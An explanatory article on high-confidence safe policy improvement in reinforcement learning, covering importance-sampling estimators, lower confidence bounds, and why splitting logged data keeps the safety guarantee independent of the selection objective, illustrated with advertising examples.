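# Choosing a safe policy with an estimated or variance-penalised objective

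## Policies, logged data and the safety requirement

Safe policy selection is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An organisation has a rule for making decisions and records of what happened under it. It wants to find a better rule from those records alone, without adopting a worse one by mistake. This requires a score that ranks the possible replacements and a test that rejects a replacement unless the records show, with high confidence, that its average result is acceptable. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) combines the score and the test in one line of mathematics. Nobody knows the average result of a rule that has never run, so the score has to be an estimate from the records, sometimes with a deduction for variance.

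### A policy for choosing advertisements

A company's website might show each visitor a series of advertisements. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) studied such a case in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, using a simulator they trained on real data from the website of one of the fifty largest American companies. At each of 20 steps, the software receives 31 numbers describing the visitor and picks one of two classes of advertisement. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The company already has a working rule for these choices and must decide whether to switch to one proposed by a learning algorithm.

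It could try the new rule on some of its visitors (an A/B test). But Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Determinism* that such tests take a lot of engineering work and risk revenue if the new rule turns out to be worse. Test capacity can also be scarce. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), writing from Meta, say in *Beyond IPS* that it is so limited that a large advertising system has to screen most of its candidates on old data first.

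Some definitions are needed before going further. A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. A *trajectory*, τ, is the full record of one run: the situations, the actions taken and the rewards received. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t-R_-}{R_+-R_-}$$

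Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In the advertising case γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. R₋ and R₊ are the smallest and largest possible totals, here 0 and 20 clicks. A visitor who clicks once has a return of 0.05.

The *expected return*, ρ(π), is the average of R(τ) over all the runs that the policy could produce. It is a fixed number, although the return varies from visitor to visitor and is zero for most of them. In the simulator, the old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086, or 0.0038 and 0.0043 after rescaling. The figures below are in clicks. Thomas and colleagues found these values by running each policy for a million simulated trajectories, which a company with only its records could not have done for the new policy.

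Those records are the *logged data*, D, a set of trajectories. Each is labelled with the policy that produced it, called a *behaviour policy*. Using these data requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. Thomas (2015) acknowledges in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that develops the same methods at length, that the guarantees do not cover changes in the environment between one run and the next. In advertising, for example, firms commonly retrain their policies every day because visitors' behaviour drifts.

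### Reweighting the log

The log records what visitors did when the behaviour policy chose the advertisements, but the company wants to know how the new policy would perform. *Importance sampling* estimates this by weighting each logged trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the behaviour policy.

In a single-step case with two advertisements, a and b, the behaviour policy shows a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, while the new policy shows a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. Each logged showing of a therefore gets the weight 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each showing of b gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Suppose the log covers 1,000 visitors, with 16 clicks on 800 showings of a and 8 clicks on 200 showings of b, for a total of 24 clicks under the old policy. After weighting, the 16 clicks on a count as 2 and the 8 clicks on b count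 as 36, so the estimate for the new policy is 38 clicks per 1,000 visitors. Applying the two click rates (2% and 4%) to the new mix of advertisements gives the same answer. The weights average 1 over the log, since 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1, so reweighting changes the mix of advertisements but keeps the total at 1,000 showings.

With more steps, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps:

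$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The importance-weighted return, R(τ)w(τ), is an unbiased estimate of ρ(π): over many possible logs it comes out right on average, provided that the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take.

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong almost every time. Over ten steps, the largest weight in the example is 4.5^10, or about 3.4 million. It belongs to the trajectory in which b appears at every step. The old policy produces that trajectory about once in ten million runs, while the new policy produces it in 35% of its runs. Nine times out of ten, a log of a million trajectories will not contain it, and the estimate will leave out that 35% of the new policy's behaviour. If the trajectory appears once, with a return of 0.1, it adds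 0.34 to the estimate.

Thomas took 500,000 trajectories from a small maze in which the behaviour policy moved at random and used them to evaluate a much better policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matches the true value to three decimals. But about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68, even though the true average cannot exceed 1.

Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proved that when the behaviour policy's choices depend on its own earlier ones, the number of logged runs needed for off-policy evaluation can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the estimator. In Jajoo's example, a logged run is informative only if the behaviour policy happened to make the same choice at every step. The best possible estimator needs 43 runs at 4 steps and 143,982 runs at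 24 steps to be right nine times in ten. This is a worst case, though, and Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, notes that for some logs a handful of runs is enough.

Importance sampling needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, but Malmir and colleagues report that multi-stage advertising systems usually do not log them, because auctions, audience targeting and business rules alter the choice after the ranking model has made it. The problem is worse in the auctions that Yeom and colleagues describe, where the highest score always wins and every other advertisement has probability zero. The importance weight is then 1 where the two policies agree and 0 where they differ, so the estimate for a new policy can never exceed the old policy's result. The company in the running case therefore has to make its choices partly at random and log the probabilities.

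When the log lacks some action that the new policy would take, the estimate errs on the low side, because returns are never negative and the missing trajectories could only have raised it. A safety test should err in this direction, which is one reason to rescale returns to [0, 1].

### What a lower confidence bound means

Estimates this noisy cannot justify a switch by themselves. The company needs a number that the true expected return is unlikely to fall below. A *lower confidence bound* at error level δ is a number L(π, D), computed from the data, such that

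$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi)\ge L(\pi,D)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The only randomness here is in D. With δ = 0.05, if the company repeatedly collected a new log and recomputed the bound each time, the bound would exceed the true expected return at most one time in twenty.

Thomas describes a misreading that came up repeatedly when presenting the work. A researcher computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 on a new policy's expected return and tells an executive that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 95%. This is wrong because the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. Once the data have been collected, the bound and the expected return are both fixed, so the expected return either is at least 0.8 or is not.

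The bound is a lower limit on ρ(π), not an estimate of it. In the advertising case, 2 million trajectories from the old policy gave the new one a 95% lower bound of 0.077 clicks, just above the old policy's 0.0765. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. The true value was about 0.086 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading such a bound as a symmetric standard error, because the bound doesn't limit how far above it the true value may be.

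A bound can also be perfectly valid and of no use. The simplest one, from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, takes the average X̄ of n weighted returns and subtracts a margin:

$$L=\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The formula gives a loose lower bound when b, the largest possible weighted return, is very large. Thomas and colleagues applied it to 100,000 trajectories of "mountain car", a standard test problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was above a billion. As a result, the formula gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that cannot be negative. Their own inequality caps large weighted returns before averaging them, which can only lower the average and so keeps the bound valid. On the same data, it gave a lower bound of 0.154.

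### The safety requirement

The company now fixes two numbers. The *baseline*, ρ₋, is the lowest expected return that it will accept, typically an estimate of what the existing policy earns. The *error level*, δ, is the highest probability that it will accept of being handed a policy below the baseline. Thomas and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments. (They call δ the "confidence level", although the confidence is 1 − δ.) An algorithm takes the two numbers and the log, and outputs either a policy or the message No Solution Found, in which case the existing policy normally stays in use. The requirement is

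$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } \rho(\pi)<\rho_-\big)\le\delta$$

An algorithm that meets the safety requirement is *safe*. Thomas and colleagues add that the requirement must hold however the user sets the algorithm's tuning parameters. They call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it gets tighter bounds from a false but reasonable assumption, for instance that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed.

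Current work keeps the requirement in nearly this form. Wang calls a rule sound if it deploys a new policy with probability at most δ whenever that policy is no better than the deployed one. Wang's version compares the new policy with the deployed policy's expected return, which is unknown, whereas the 2015 version uses a number fixed in advance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares the new policy with a baseline policy, but allows it to fall slightly short.

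A policy is *good* if ρ(π) ≥ ρ₋, which depends on how it performs in its environment and cannot be known for certain from the log. It is *certified* if its lower confidence bound, computed from the log, reaches the baseline. A bad policy can be certified if the log happens to be misleading, and a good one can go uncertified if there is too little data. For example, the new advertising policy was better than the old one, but its bound cleared the old policy's result so narrowly at 2 million trajectories that a much smaller log would probably have left it uncertified. Thomas and colleagues also call certified policies "safe", but the safety requirement applies to the algorithm.

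Meeting the requirement at δ = 0.05 also does not, by itself, justify 95% confidence that a returned policy is good. Thomas shows this with an algorithm that ignores the data, answers No Solution Found 95% of the time, and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. If 1,000 companies run it, each with a baseline so high that no policy could reach it, about 50 receive a policy, and all 50 policies are bad. The algorithm is still safe because each company had only a 5% chance of receiving a bad policy. An algorithm that always answers No Solution Found is even safer, but useless. A useful algorithm must return good policies often, and the ranking affects how often it does.

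### The 2015 selection rule

More than one policy may deserve certification. Thomas and colleagues would have the algorithm return the one with the best predicted performance:

$$\pi'\in\arg\max_{\text{certified }\pi}\;g(\pi\mid D)$$

The *selection objective*, g(π|D), is a number computed from the log as a prediction of ρ(π). They used weighted importance sampling for it, a less noisy but biased relative of the method above. Their algorithm applies the rule by searching one part of the log for a single *candidate policy* and running the *safety test* on the other part, which is how it meets the requirement. (Readers who go on to the literature on Seldonian algorithms, a framework for learning under constraints on behaviour, should watch the letters. Pages on the subject from the University of Massachusetts Amherst use f for the objective and g for the constraint, with g above zero meaning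 undesirable behaviour.)

Suppose the baseline is 0.0765 clicks and there are three proposals. The first has an estimated return of 0.120 clicks and a lower bound of 0.041, the second has an estimate of 0.086 and a bound of 0.077, and the third has an estimate of 0.083 and a bound of 0.079. The rule discards the first proposal whether g is the estimate or the lower bound, because the proposal's lower bound is below the baseline. It returns the second proposal if g is the estimate and the third if g is the lower bound.

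An algorithm cannot use the expected return as g because, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes of learning from logged data generally, the expected return cannot be computed directly and must be estimated. The safety requirement still applies to the true expected return, ρ. A safe algorithm must therefore keep the probability of returning a policy whose ρ is below the baseline to at most δ, however poorly g ranks the policies.

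## Why the guarantee holds whatever the selection objective

Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the trajectories into a training set, which their algorithm searches for a candidate, and the rest into a test set, which it keeps for the safety test:

$$\pi_c\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,g(\pi\mid D_{\text{train}}),\qquad\text{return }\pi_c\text{ if }L(\pi_c,D_{\text{test}})\ge\rho_-$$

If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found rather than trying the second-best policy. In the advertising case, a log of 2 million trajectories would be split into 400,000 for the search and 1.6 million for the test. The search can use any method that produces a single policy, including a standard learning algorithm that does not account for safety.

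### The proof

The proof assumes that the trajectories are independent of one another and that the lower bound is valid at error level δ for any policy fixed in advance.

Let d be a particular outcome of the training set, together with any random numbers the search uses. Given d, the search returns a single policy, π_c(d). The test trajectories are independent of d, so knowing d does not change their probabilities, and the candidate can be treated as if it had been fixed in advance.

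If the candidate is good, returning it is no error. If it is bad, then ρ(π_c) < ρ₋, and the algorithm returns it only when L ≥ ρ₋. Together these mean that L > ρ(π_c), so the bound has exceeded the true expected return, which happens with probability at most δ. This is true for every d, so it is also true on average over training sets:

$$\Pr(\text{the algorithm returns a bad policy})\;\le\;\delta\cdot\Pr(\pi_c\text{ is bad})\;\le\;\delta$$

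The score g determines which policy is chosen from each training set, but the argument holds for every policy, so it doesn't depend on g. The score could be an accurate estimate, an estimate with a variance penalty, or an arbitrary ranking such as alphabetical order. Even if an adversary knew every policy's true return and submitted the worst one each time, that policy would pass the test at most 5% of the time at δ = 0.05, provided the adversary had not seen the test set.

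g affects the error rate only through the middle term. If only a tenth of the candidates are bad, the algorithm returns a bad policy at most 0.5% of the time. A better score can reduce the error rate further below δ, which remains an upper bound however poor the score is.

The same proof covers much more complicated searches. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model to be helpful, then use held-out prompts to test whether its average harmfulness score stays under a limit. Because harm is a cost, they need an upper bound instead of a lower one. Their proof relies on the held-out scores being independent, unbiased estimates of the trained model's expected harmfulness, and assumes nothing about how the training went.

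They also ran the whole procedure 30 times at δ = 0.1 and never got an unsafe model. This is limited evidence for the guarantee, which rests on the proof. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 9.5% would produce no unsafe models in 30 runs about one time in twenty. Every candidate also passed the test and turned out to be safe, so the test was never tried on an unsafe one.

Conditioning on the training set only works if the designers settle everything else before they look at the test set. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method that certifies a low quantile of a policy's returns instead of their average, applies this requirement to the candidate policies, the thresholds for capping weights, the tuning parameters, the preprocessing and the rule for breaking ties. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) also conditions on the training set, treating everything learned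 from it as fixed.

### Testing against the true return

Thomas and colleagues call their guarantee "uncompromising" because it concerns the true expected return, which nobody observes. Importance sampling makes this possible. It is unbiased, so the average weighted return in the test set varies around ρ(π_c), regardless of the predicted return. The lower bound accounts for this variation.

Suppose that g predicts 0.120 clicks for a candidate whose true value is 0.060, and that the baseline is 0.0765. The weighted returns in the test set will average around 0.060. The candidate passes only if its lower bound is at least 0.0165 above its true value. A valid bound exceeds the true value at most 5% of the time, so the candidate passes at most 5% of the time. The test doesn't use g's prediction, so it would have been the same if g had predicted 0.061 and the candidate had still been selected.

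A rule that subtracted a safety margin from g and compared the result with the baseline would be only as reliable as g. With a margin of 0.03, the same candidate would score 0.090 and pass.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting the log has a drawback, because both the search and the test would work better with all of it. In preliminary experiments, Thomas tried searching the whole log for the policy with the highest lower bound and returning it if that bound reached the baseline, but the error rates were much too high.

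Suppose 20 policies are all bad, and each gets an independent test that a bad policy passes with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The policy with the highest bound passes whenever any of them does, so the algorithm returns a bad policy 64% of the time. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*.

Tests on a single log are not independent, because they share the same trajectories. If the false passes tend to coincide, the error rate falls back towards 5%. If they never coincide, their probabilities add up, and with 20 policies the total reaches 100%. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gives the general worst case as δ times the number of policies, up to a maximum of 1. A search over continuous policy parameters covers so many policies that this bound reaches 1 and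 guarantees nothing.

The proof fails here because the training and test sets are the same. Fixing the training set also fixes the test set, so nothing random is left for the 5% probability to apply to. A policy that scores best on a particular log probably did so partly by luck, and testing it on the same log counts that luck as evidence for the policy.

Here the error rate depends on g. If g ranks the 20 policies alphabetically, the log doesn't influence the choice, only one test takes place, and the error rate stays at 5% even without a split. If g is the lower bound itself, the error rate is 64%. Using an estimate of the expected return as g would give an error rate between these two, because the policy with the highest estimate often, but not always, has the highest bound.

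The problem can also come back after a proper split. Say a team gets No Solution Found, changes the score and submits a new candidate to the same test set. If it tests five candidates this way and learns only whether each passed, its chance of ending up with a bad policy can be as high as 25%. If it also sees the bounds, it can adjust the next candidate to suit the test set, which can raise the risk further.

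Thomas's solution is to test only one policy. A drug trial may have to check many symptoms, but a company needs just one better policy. (Thomas and colleagues knowingly relax this in Daedalus2, a version of their algorithm for repeated improvements, which reuses old test data to get tighter bounds.)

The other option is to use stricter tests. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) split their data in the same way but test up to five candidates in turn, each at an error level of 0.01, and return the first one that passes. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of returning a policy worse than the baseline stayed at or below 5%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses simultaneous bounds, which hold for all the candidates at once.

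### Exact and approximate bounds

The proof also assumes that the bound is valid. An *exact* bound has an error probability of at most δ for any distribution of the weighted returns, given independence and sometimes a known range. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound is exact, and so is the bound that Thomas and colleagues get by capping large weighted returns. But because an exact bound must hold for even the worst possible distribution, it is usually much lower than necessary. An *approximate* bound relies instead on an assumption about how the average varies from sample to sample.

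Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The bound is

$$L=\bar X-\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted returns in the sample and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 0.05. The largest possible weighted return, which made the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound useless for mountain car, does not appear in the formula.

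The *bootstrap* estimates the distribution of the average from the data. It draws n weighted returns from the sample with replacement, records their average, repeats this 2,000 times, and takes roughly the 5th percentile of these averages as the bound. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which shifts the percentile to allow for skewed data.

The 2015 paper and Thomas's dissertation both test these bounds on samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. The true mean is 100, and a 95% lower bound above it counts as an error. The exact bounds produced no errors in the paper's 100,000 trials or the dissertation's million. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and rose towards 5% as the samples grew. The rate is below 5% here because a sample with too high an average usually has a few very large values, which also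 raise the standard deviation and widen the margin subtracted from the average.

The paper, which uses samples of 20 to 2,000, reports that the bootstrap's error rate stays around the correct 5% throughout. The dissertation, which goes down to samples of 5, reports a rate above 5%, though close to it over most of the range. The extra trials can't explain much of this difference, because 100,000 trials already measure a 5% rate to within about 0.15 percentage points, so the smaller samples probably explain more. It is safer to plan with the dissertation's result and assume that the bootstrap's error rate slightly exceeds δ.

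The gamma distribution is also an easy test. The largest value in a sample of 2,000 is typically about five times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain car data was about 1,650 times the mean.

Thomas also measured error rates on actual policies. In the small maze, the exact bounds had error rates near zero, while those of the t-test and the ordinary bootstrap were around 5%. There were only 100 trials per setting, so these rates have a standard error of about two percentage points. With weighted importance sampling, the bootstrap's bound exceeded the new policy's true return far more than 5% of the time when there were few trajectories and the new policy was worse than the old one.

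This happens because weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels out and leaves an ordinary return of the old policy. With few trajectories, the bound is closer to a bound on the old policy's performance than on the new one's. Thomas argues that this does little harm when the baseline is the old policy's performance, because a lower bound on that performance will rarely exceed it. The argument fails if the company accepts a lower baseline. For example, if the old policy earns 0.0765 clicks and the baseline is 0.070, a new policy that earns only 0.065 could pass because of the old policy's results.

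The same estimator is harmless as g, where its bias can only affect which candidate reaches the test.

Exact bounds need a lot of data. With 50 mountain car trajectories, the algorithm never changed the policy when it used the exact bound, though it did find improvements with 900. With the bootstrap, Thomas and colleagues could certify improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. In their experiments with repeated improvements, fewer than 0.6% of trials in any setting produced a wrongly certified policy, even with the approximate bounds. We would expect such a low error rate if most of the candidates were good, so it is little evidence of how the bounds would perform on bad ones. Thomas also defends the bootstrap by noting that medical researchers rely on it, but that is little reassurance about importance-weighted returns, where one trajectory can outweigh thousands of others.

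### When the environment changes

Even a valid bound covers only the environment that produced the log, and visitors' tastes may have moved on since then.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) respond by testing a forecast in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an environment, and a non-stationary one changes over time. Their method, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate how well a policy would have done in each past episode. It fits a smooth curve through these estimates and extends it to a future date. SPIN gets a margin of error from the *wild bootstrap*, which randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the curve and the estimates, refits the curve and repeats this many times. The existing policy's performance may drift too, so SPIN computes an upper bound for the existing policy and a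 lower bound for the candidate, each at half the error level. It switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

Chandak and colleagues tried this on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests follow a seasonal cycle, with a target error rate of 5%. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method violated the safety requirement, for each speed at which interests changed.

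| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| SPIN, with candidates chosen by predicted average | 0.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecasts but no safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The test that assumes no change failed two to four times as often as it should have, and it did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes the estimates noisier, which widens the margins, so fewer candidates pass. Slow change leaves the margins narrow but centres them on an outdated value.

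Comparing the first two rows directly tests whether g affects safety. SPIN normally chooses the candidate with the highest lower bound. For the second row, Chandak and colleagues instead chose the candidate with the highest predicted average performance and kept the same test. The violation rates changed by at most half a percentage point.

SPIN itself slightly exceeded its target error rate when change was faster, and its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that the error rate approaches the target as the number of past episodes grows. The guarantee assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend, so it gives no protection against a sudden jump. It also assumes that past decisions do not cause the change, which would be false for a company whose visitors gradually tire of its advertisements. When nothing changed, SPIN's extra caution led to a smaller average improvement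 over the existing policy, 0.62 against 0.85 for the ordinary test.

### How far to trust a returned policy

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee describes the algorithm before it runs, not a policy that it has returned. Thomas's counterexample, the algorithm that ignores the data, is the extreme case of a general relation:

$$\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{returned})\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{returned})}$$

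At δ = 0.05, an algorithm that returns a policy in half of its runs may be wrong in up to 10% of those runs. One that returns a policy in only 5% of its runs may be wrong every time it does, as in the counterexample. For an algorithm that never returns a policy, the left-hand side is undefined because there are no returned policies to evaluate.

A poor g can make a large share of the returned policies bad, even though the algorithm still satisfies the safety requirement. Suppose that 1,000 companies run the two-step algorithm, and that good candidates pass the test 80% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. If g yields a good candidate for only 100 companies, 80 of them receive a good policy and 45 of the other 900 receive a bad one, so more than a third of the returned policies are bad. If g yields a good candidate for 900 companies, 720 receive a good policy and 5 of the other 100 receive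 a bad one, so less than 1% of the returned policies are bad.

Thomas and colleagues (2017) reject the requirement that each returned policy be good with probability 95%, because a particular policy's probability of being good can only be 0 or 1. The algorithm's output varies with the data, so the probability that it returns a good policy can be between 0 and 1.

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, has a stronger guarantee: with high confidence, it will improve any policy that is far enough from the best one. The trivial algorithm cannot meet this guarantee. But Thomas found that in the small maze, conservative policy iteration needs more trajectories to make a single improvement than the split-and-test methods need to get close to the best policy.

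## Estimates of expected return used to rank policies

An exact safety test places much stricter requirements on an estimate than ranking does. The exact bounds in Thomas's work average many independent numbers, one per trajectory. Each number must be nonnegative and have an expected value no greater than ρ(π). A selection objective only has to rank better policies higher. If every candidate's score is 0.02 too low, the search still picks the same policy. Errors that differ between candidates can change the order, so accepting some bias in g can be worthwhile if it reduces noise.

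In 2015, Thomas and colleagues chose weighted importance sampling for g, accepting its bias in return for lower variance.

### Ordinary and weighted importance sampling

*Ordinary importance sampling* is the method introduced earlier. It adds up the weighted returns and divides by the number of trajectories, n. *Weighted importance sampling* divides the same total by the sum of the weights:

$$\text{IS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i\qquad\qquad\text{WIS}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}$$

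Here R_i is the return of trajectory i and w_i is its weight.

In the earlier single-step case, the old policy shows a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and the new policy shows them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The weights are therefore 0.125 for a and 4.5 for b. If a always earns 0.5 and b always earns 1, the new policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95, and the old policy's is 0.6. The table shows the two estimators' results for the new policy from logs of ten visitors.

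| Log | Chance of this log | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a, 0 b | 11% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 9 a, 1 b | 27% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 8 a, 2 b | 30% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 a, 3 b | 20% | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| 6 a, 4 b | 9% | 1.84 | 0.98 |

With 9 a's and 1 b, the weighted returns add up to 9 × 0.125 × 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.06, and the weights add up to 5.63. The ordinary estimate divides the weighted returns by the number of visitors, 10, to get 0.51, while the weighted estimate divides them by the sum of the weights to get 0.90. With 6 a's and 4 b's, the ordinary estimate is 1.84, although no policy can earn more than 1. The weighted estimate can't exceed 1 because it is a weighted average of the returns visitors produced.

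The ordinary estimate equals the weighted estimate multiplied by the average weight in the log. That average has a mean of 1 across many logs, but it is 0.56 in the log with one b and 1.88 in the log with four. It depends only on how often b happened to appear, not on what b earns, so in this example it adds only noise to the ordinary estimate.

With no b in the log, weighted sampling gives 0.50, the average of the logged rewards. The estimate is biased towards the old policy's results. Over many logs of a single visitor, it averages 0.6, the old policy's true value. With ten visitors it averages 0.90, and as the log grows it approaches 0.95, the new policy's true value. Statisticians call an estimator *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the data grows, so weighted sampling is biased but consistent. It tends to underrate policies that are better than the old one and overrate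 those that are worse.

Ordinary sampling is unbiased here, but its root-mean-square error over logs of ten is 0.56, compared with 0.15 for weighted sampling. Almost all of the weighted error comes from logs without a b. Ordinary sampling scores the new policy below the old policy's logged average in the 38% of logs with at most one b. Weighted sampling never does, though it scores the new policy equal to that average when b is missing.

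The same estimator is unsuitable for an exact test, because an exact bound averages estimates from separate trajectories and this estimator produces only one estimate for the whole log.

Consistency also requires the log to cover every action that the new policy might take. Thomas gives a counterexample with two outcomes, worth 0 and 1, which the new policy produces equally often. Its true value is therefore 0.5. If the old policy only produces the outcome worth 1, weighted sampling estimates the new policy's value as 1, however large the log. Ordinary sampling gives 0.5 here, and in general its average cannot exceed the true value. A company that switches to weighted sampling for g therefore has even more reason to make some of its choices at random.

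### Weighting each reward separately

When a policy makes several decisions in a row, both estimators multiply every reward by the weight of the entire trajectory. This is wasteful because an advertisement on the tenth visit cannot affect a click on the first. Suppose a visitor sees advertisement b once, clicks, and then sees advertisement a nine times. The probability ratio for the first step is 4.5, but the trajectory's weight is about 0.00000003, so the click contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

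*Per-decision importance sampling* (PDIS), which Precup introduced in 2000, gives each reward a weight based only on the steps up to that point. Let w_{i,t} be the product of the first t probability ratios in trajectory i. Then

$$\text{PDIS}=\frac{1}{R_+-R_-}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_{i}w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{n}-R_-\right)$$

This amounts to running ordinary importance sampling separately for each time step and adding up the results. Thomas's dissertation introduces *consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling* (CWPDIS), which runs weighted importance sampling for each step instead:

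$$\text{CWPDIS}=\frac{1}{R_+-R_-}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_{i}w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{\sum_{i}w_{i,t}}-R_-\right)$$

Both formulas require the return to be a sum of rewards, as it is for clicks.

| Estimator | Bias | Consistent | Typical variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (IS) | None | Yes | Highest |
| Weighted (WIS) | Towards the old policy's return | Yes | Far lower than IS |
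| Per-decision (PDIS) | None | Yes | Usually well below IS, often close to WIS |
| CWPDIS | Towards the old policy's return | Yes | Similar to WIS, or lower when rewards come throughout the run |

The entries for bias and consistency assume that the log covers the new policy's actions. Those for variance summarise Thomas's experiments in the small maze, which compared the estimators' squared errors over 1,000 repetitions. Weighted sampling usually had an error several orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling. CWPDIS did about as well as weighted sampling when most of the reward came at the end of a run, because the per-decision weight at that point is the weight of the whole trajectory. When the rewards were spread over long runs, weighted sampling had four times the squared error of CWPDIS. Advertising resembles this second case because clicks can come on any visit. The 2015 paper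 used weighted sampling for g, and the dissertation used the newer CWPDIS.

PDIS is unbiased and fairly precise, but it can still be unsuitable for an exact test. On 500,000 maze trajectories, its estimates ranged from 0.80 to 1.60, around a true value of 0.90, while those from ordinary importance sampling ranged from about 0 to 68. But rewards in the maze can be negative, and a negative reward could in principle be multiplied by an enormous weight. Thomas could rule out only values below about −10⁵⁸, which makes an exact bound useless. For exact tests, Thomas shifts the rewards so that none is negative, weights them, and then undoes the shift. The resulting estimates are never negative, but they lose most of the precision, and the largest on the same data was 60.

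An estimator can be inconsistent and still rank policies correctly. Precup's own weighted version of PDIS divides by the sum of the weights over all trajectories and all steps. Thomas points out that this estimator converges to the wrong number, and leaves it out of the experiments for that reason. With 20 steps, γ = 1 and R₋ = 0, it converges to a twentieth of the expected return. Since this would be true for every policy, their order would be unchanged in the limit.

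None of these formulas helps much when the log contains nothing like the new policy's behaviour. In one of Thomas's comparisons, half of the new policy's runs followed a single trajectory that the old policy produced with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. After 4 million logged trajectories, PDIS, weighted sampling and CWPDIS all gave estimates close to the old policy's value of 0.90, well short of the new policy's 0.97. The ordinary estimate never exceeded about 0.2. The weighted estimates look more plausible, but they mostly describe the old policy.

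### A prediction for a marketing campaign

Thomas tried CWPDIS on a second advertising problem. The simulator was again built from real data, but for a different company's website. Each trajectory has ten visits, and the rescaled return is the click-through rate, the share of advertisements that visitors click. The existing policy had a rate of 0.00432. The log contained 100,000 trajectories, 90% from that policy and 10% from one that chose at random between the two classes of advertisement. Companies commonly choose at random for a small share of visitors to make later analysis easier.

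From this log, CWPDIS predicted a rate of 0.00484 for a new policy. The exact 95% lower bound was 0.00447, high enough to certify the policy against a baseline of 0.00432. Thomas then ran the new policy in the simulator for 2 million trajectories and found a rate of 0.004957. The prediction was thus about 2% too low, whereas the bound was 10% below the true rate. (Thomas calls the prediction an 8% improvement, but 0.00484 is 12% above the existing policy's rate. It is 8% above the lower bound.)

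Thomas attributes the shortfall in the prediction to the bias of CWPDIS towards the policies in the log, which were worse. That bias would lower the prediction, but this was a single log, and chance could account for much of the 0.00012 shortfall. Even if the company had run the new policy on 100,000 visitors, it would have seen only about 5,000 clicks, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.00007.

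### Estimates from a model

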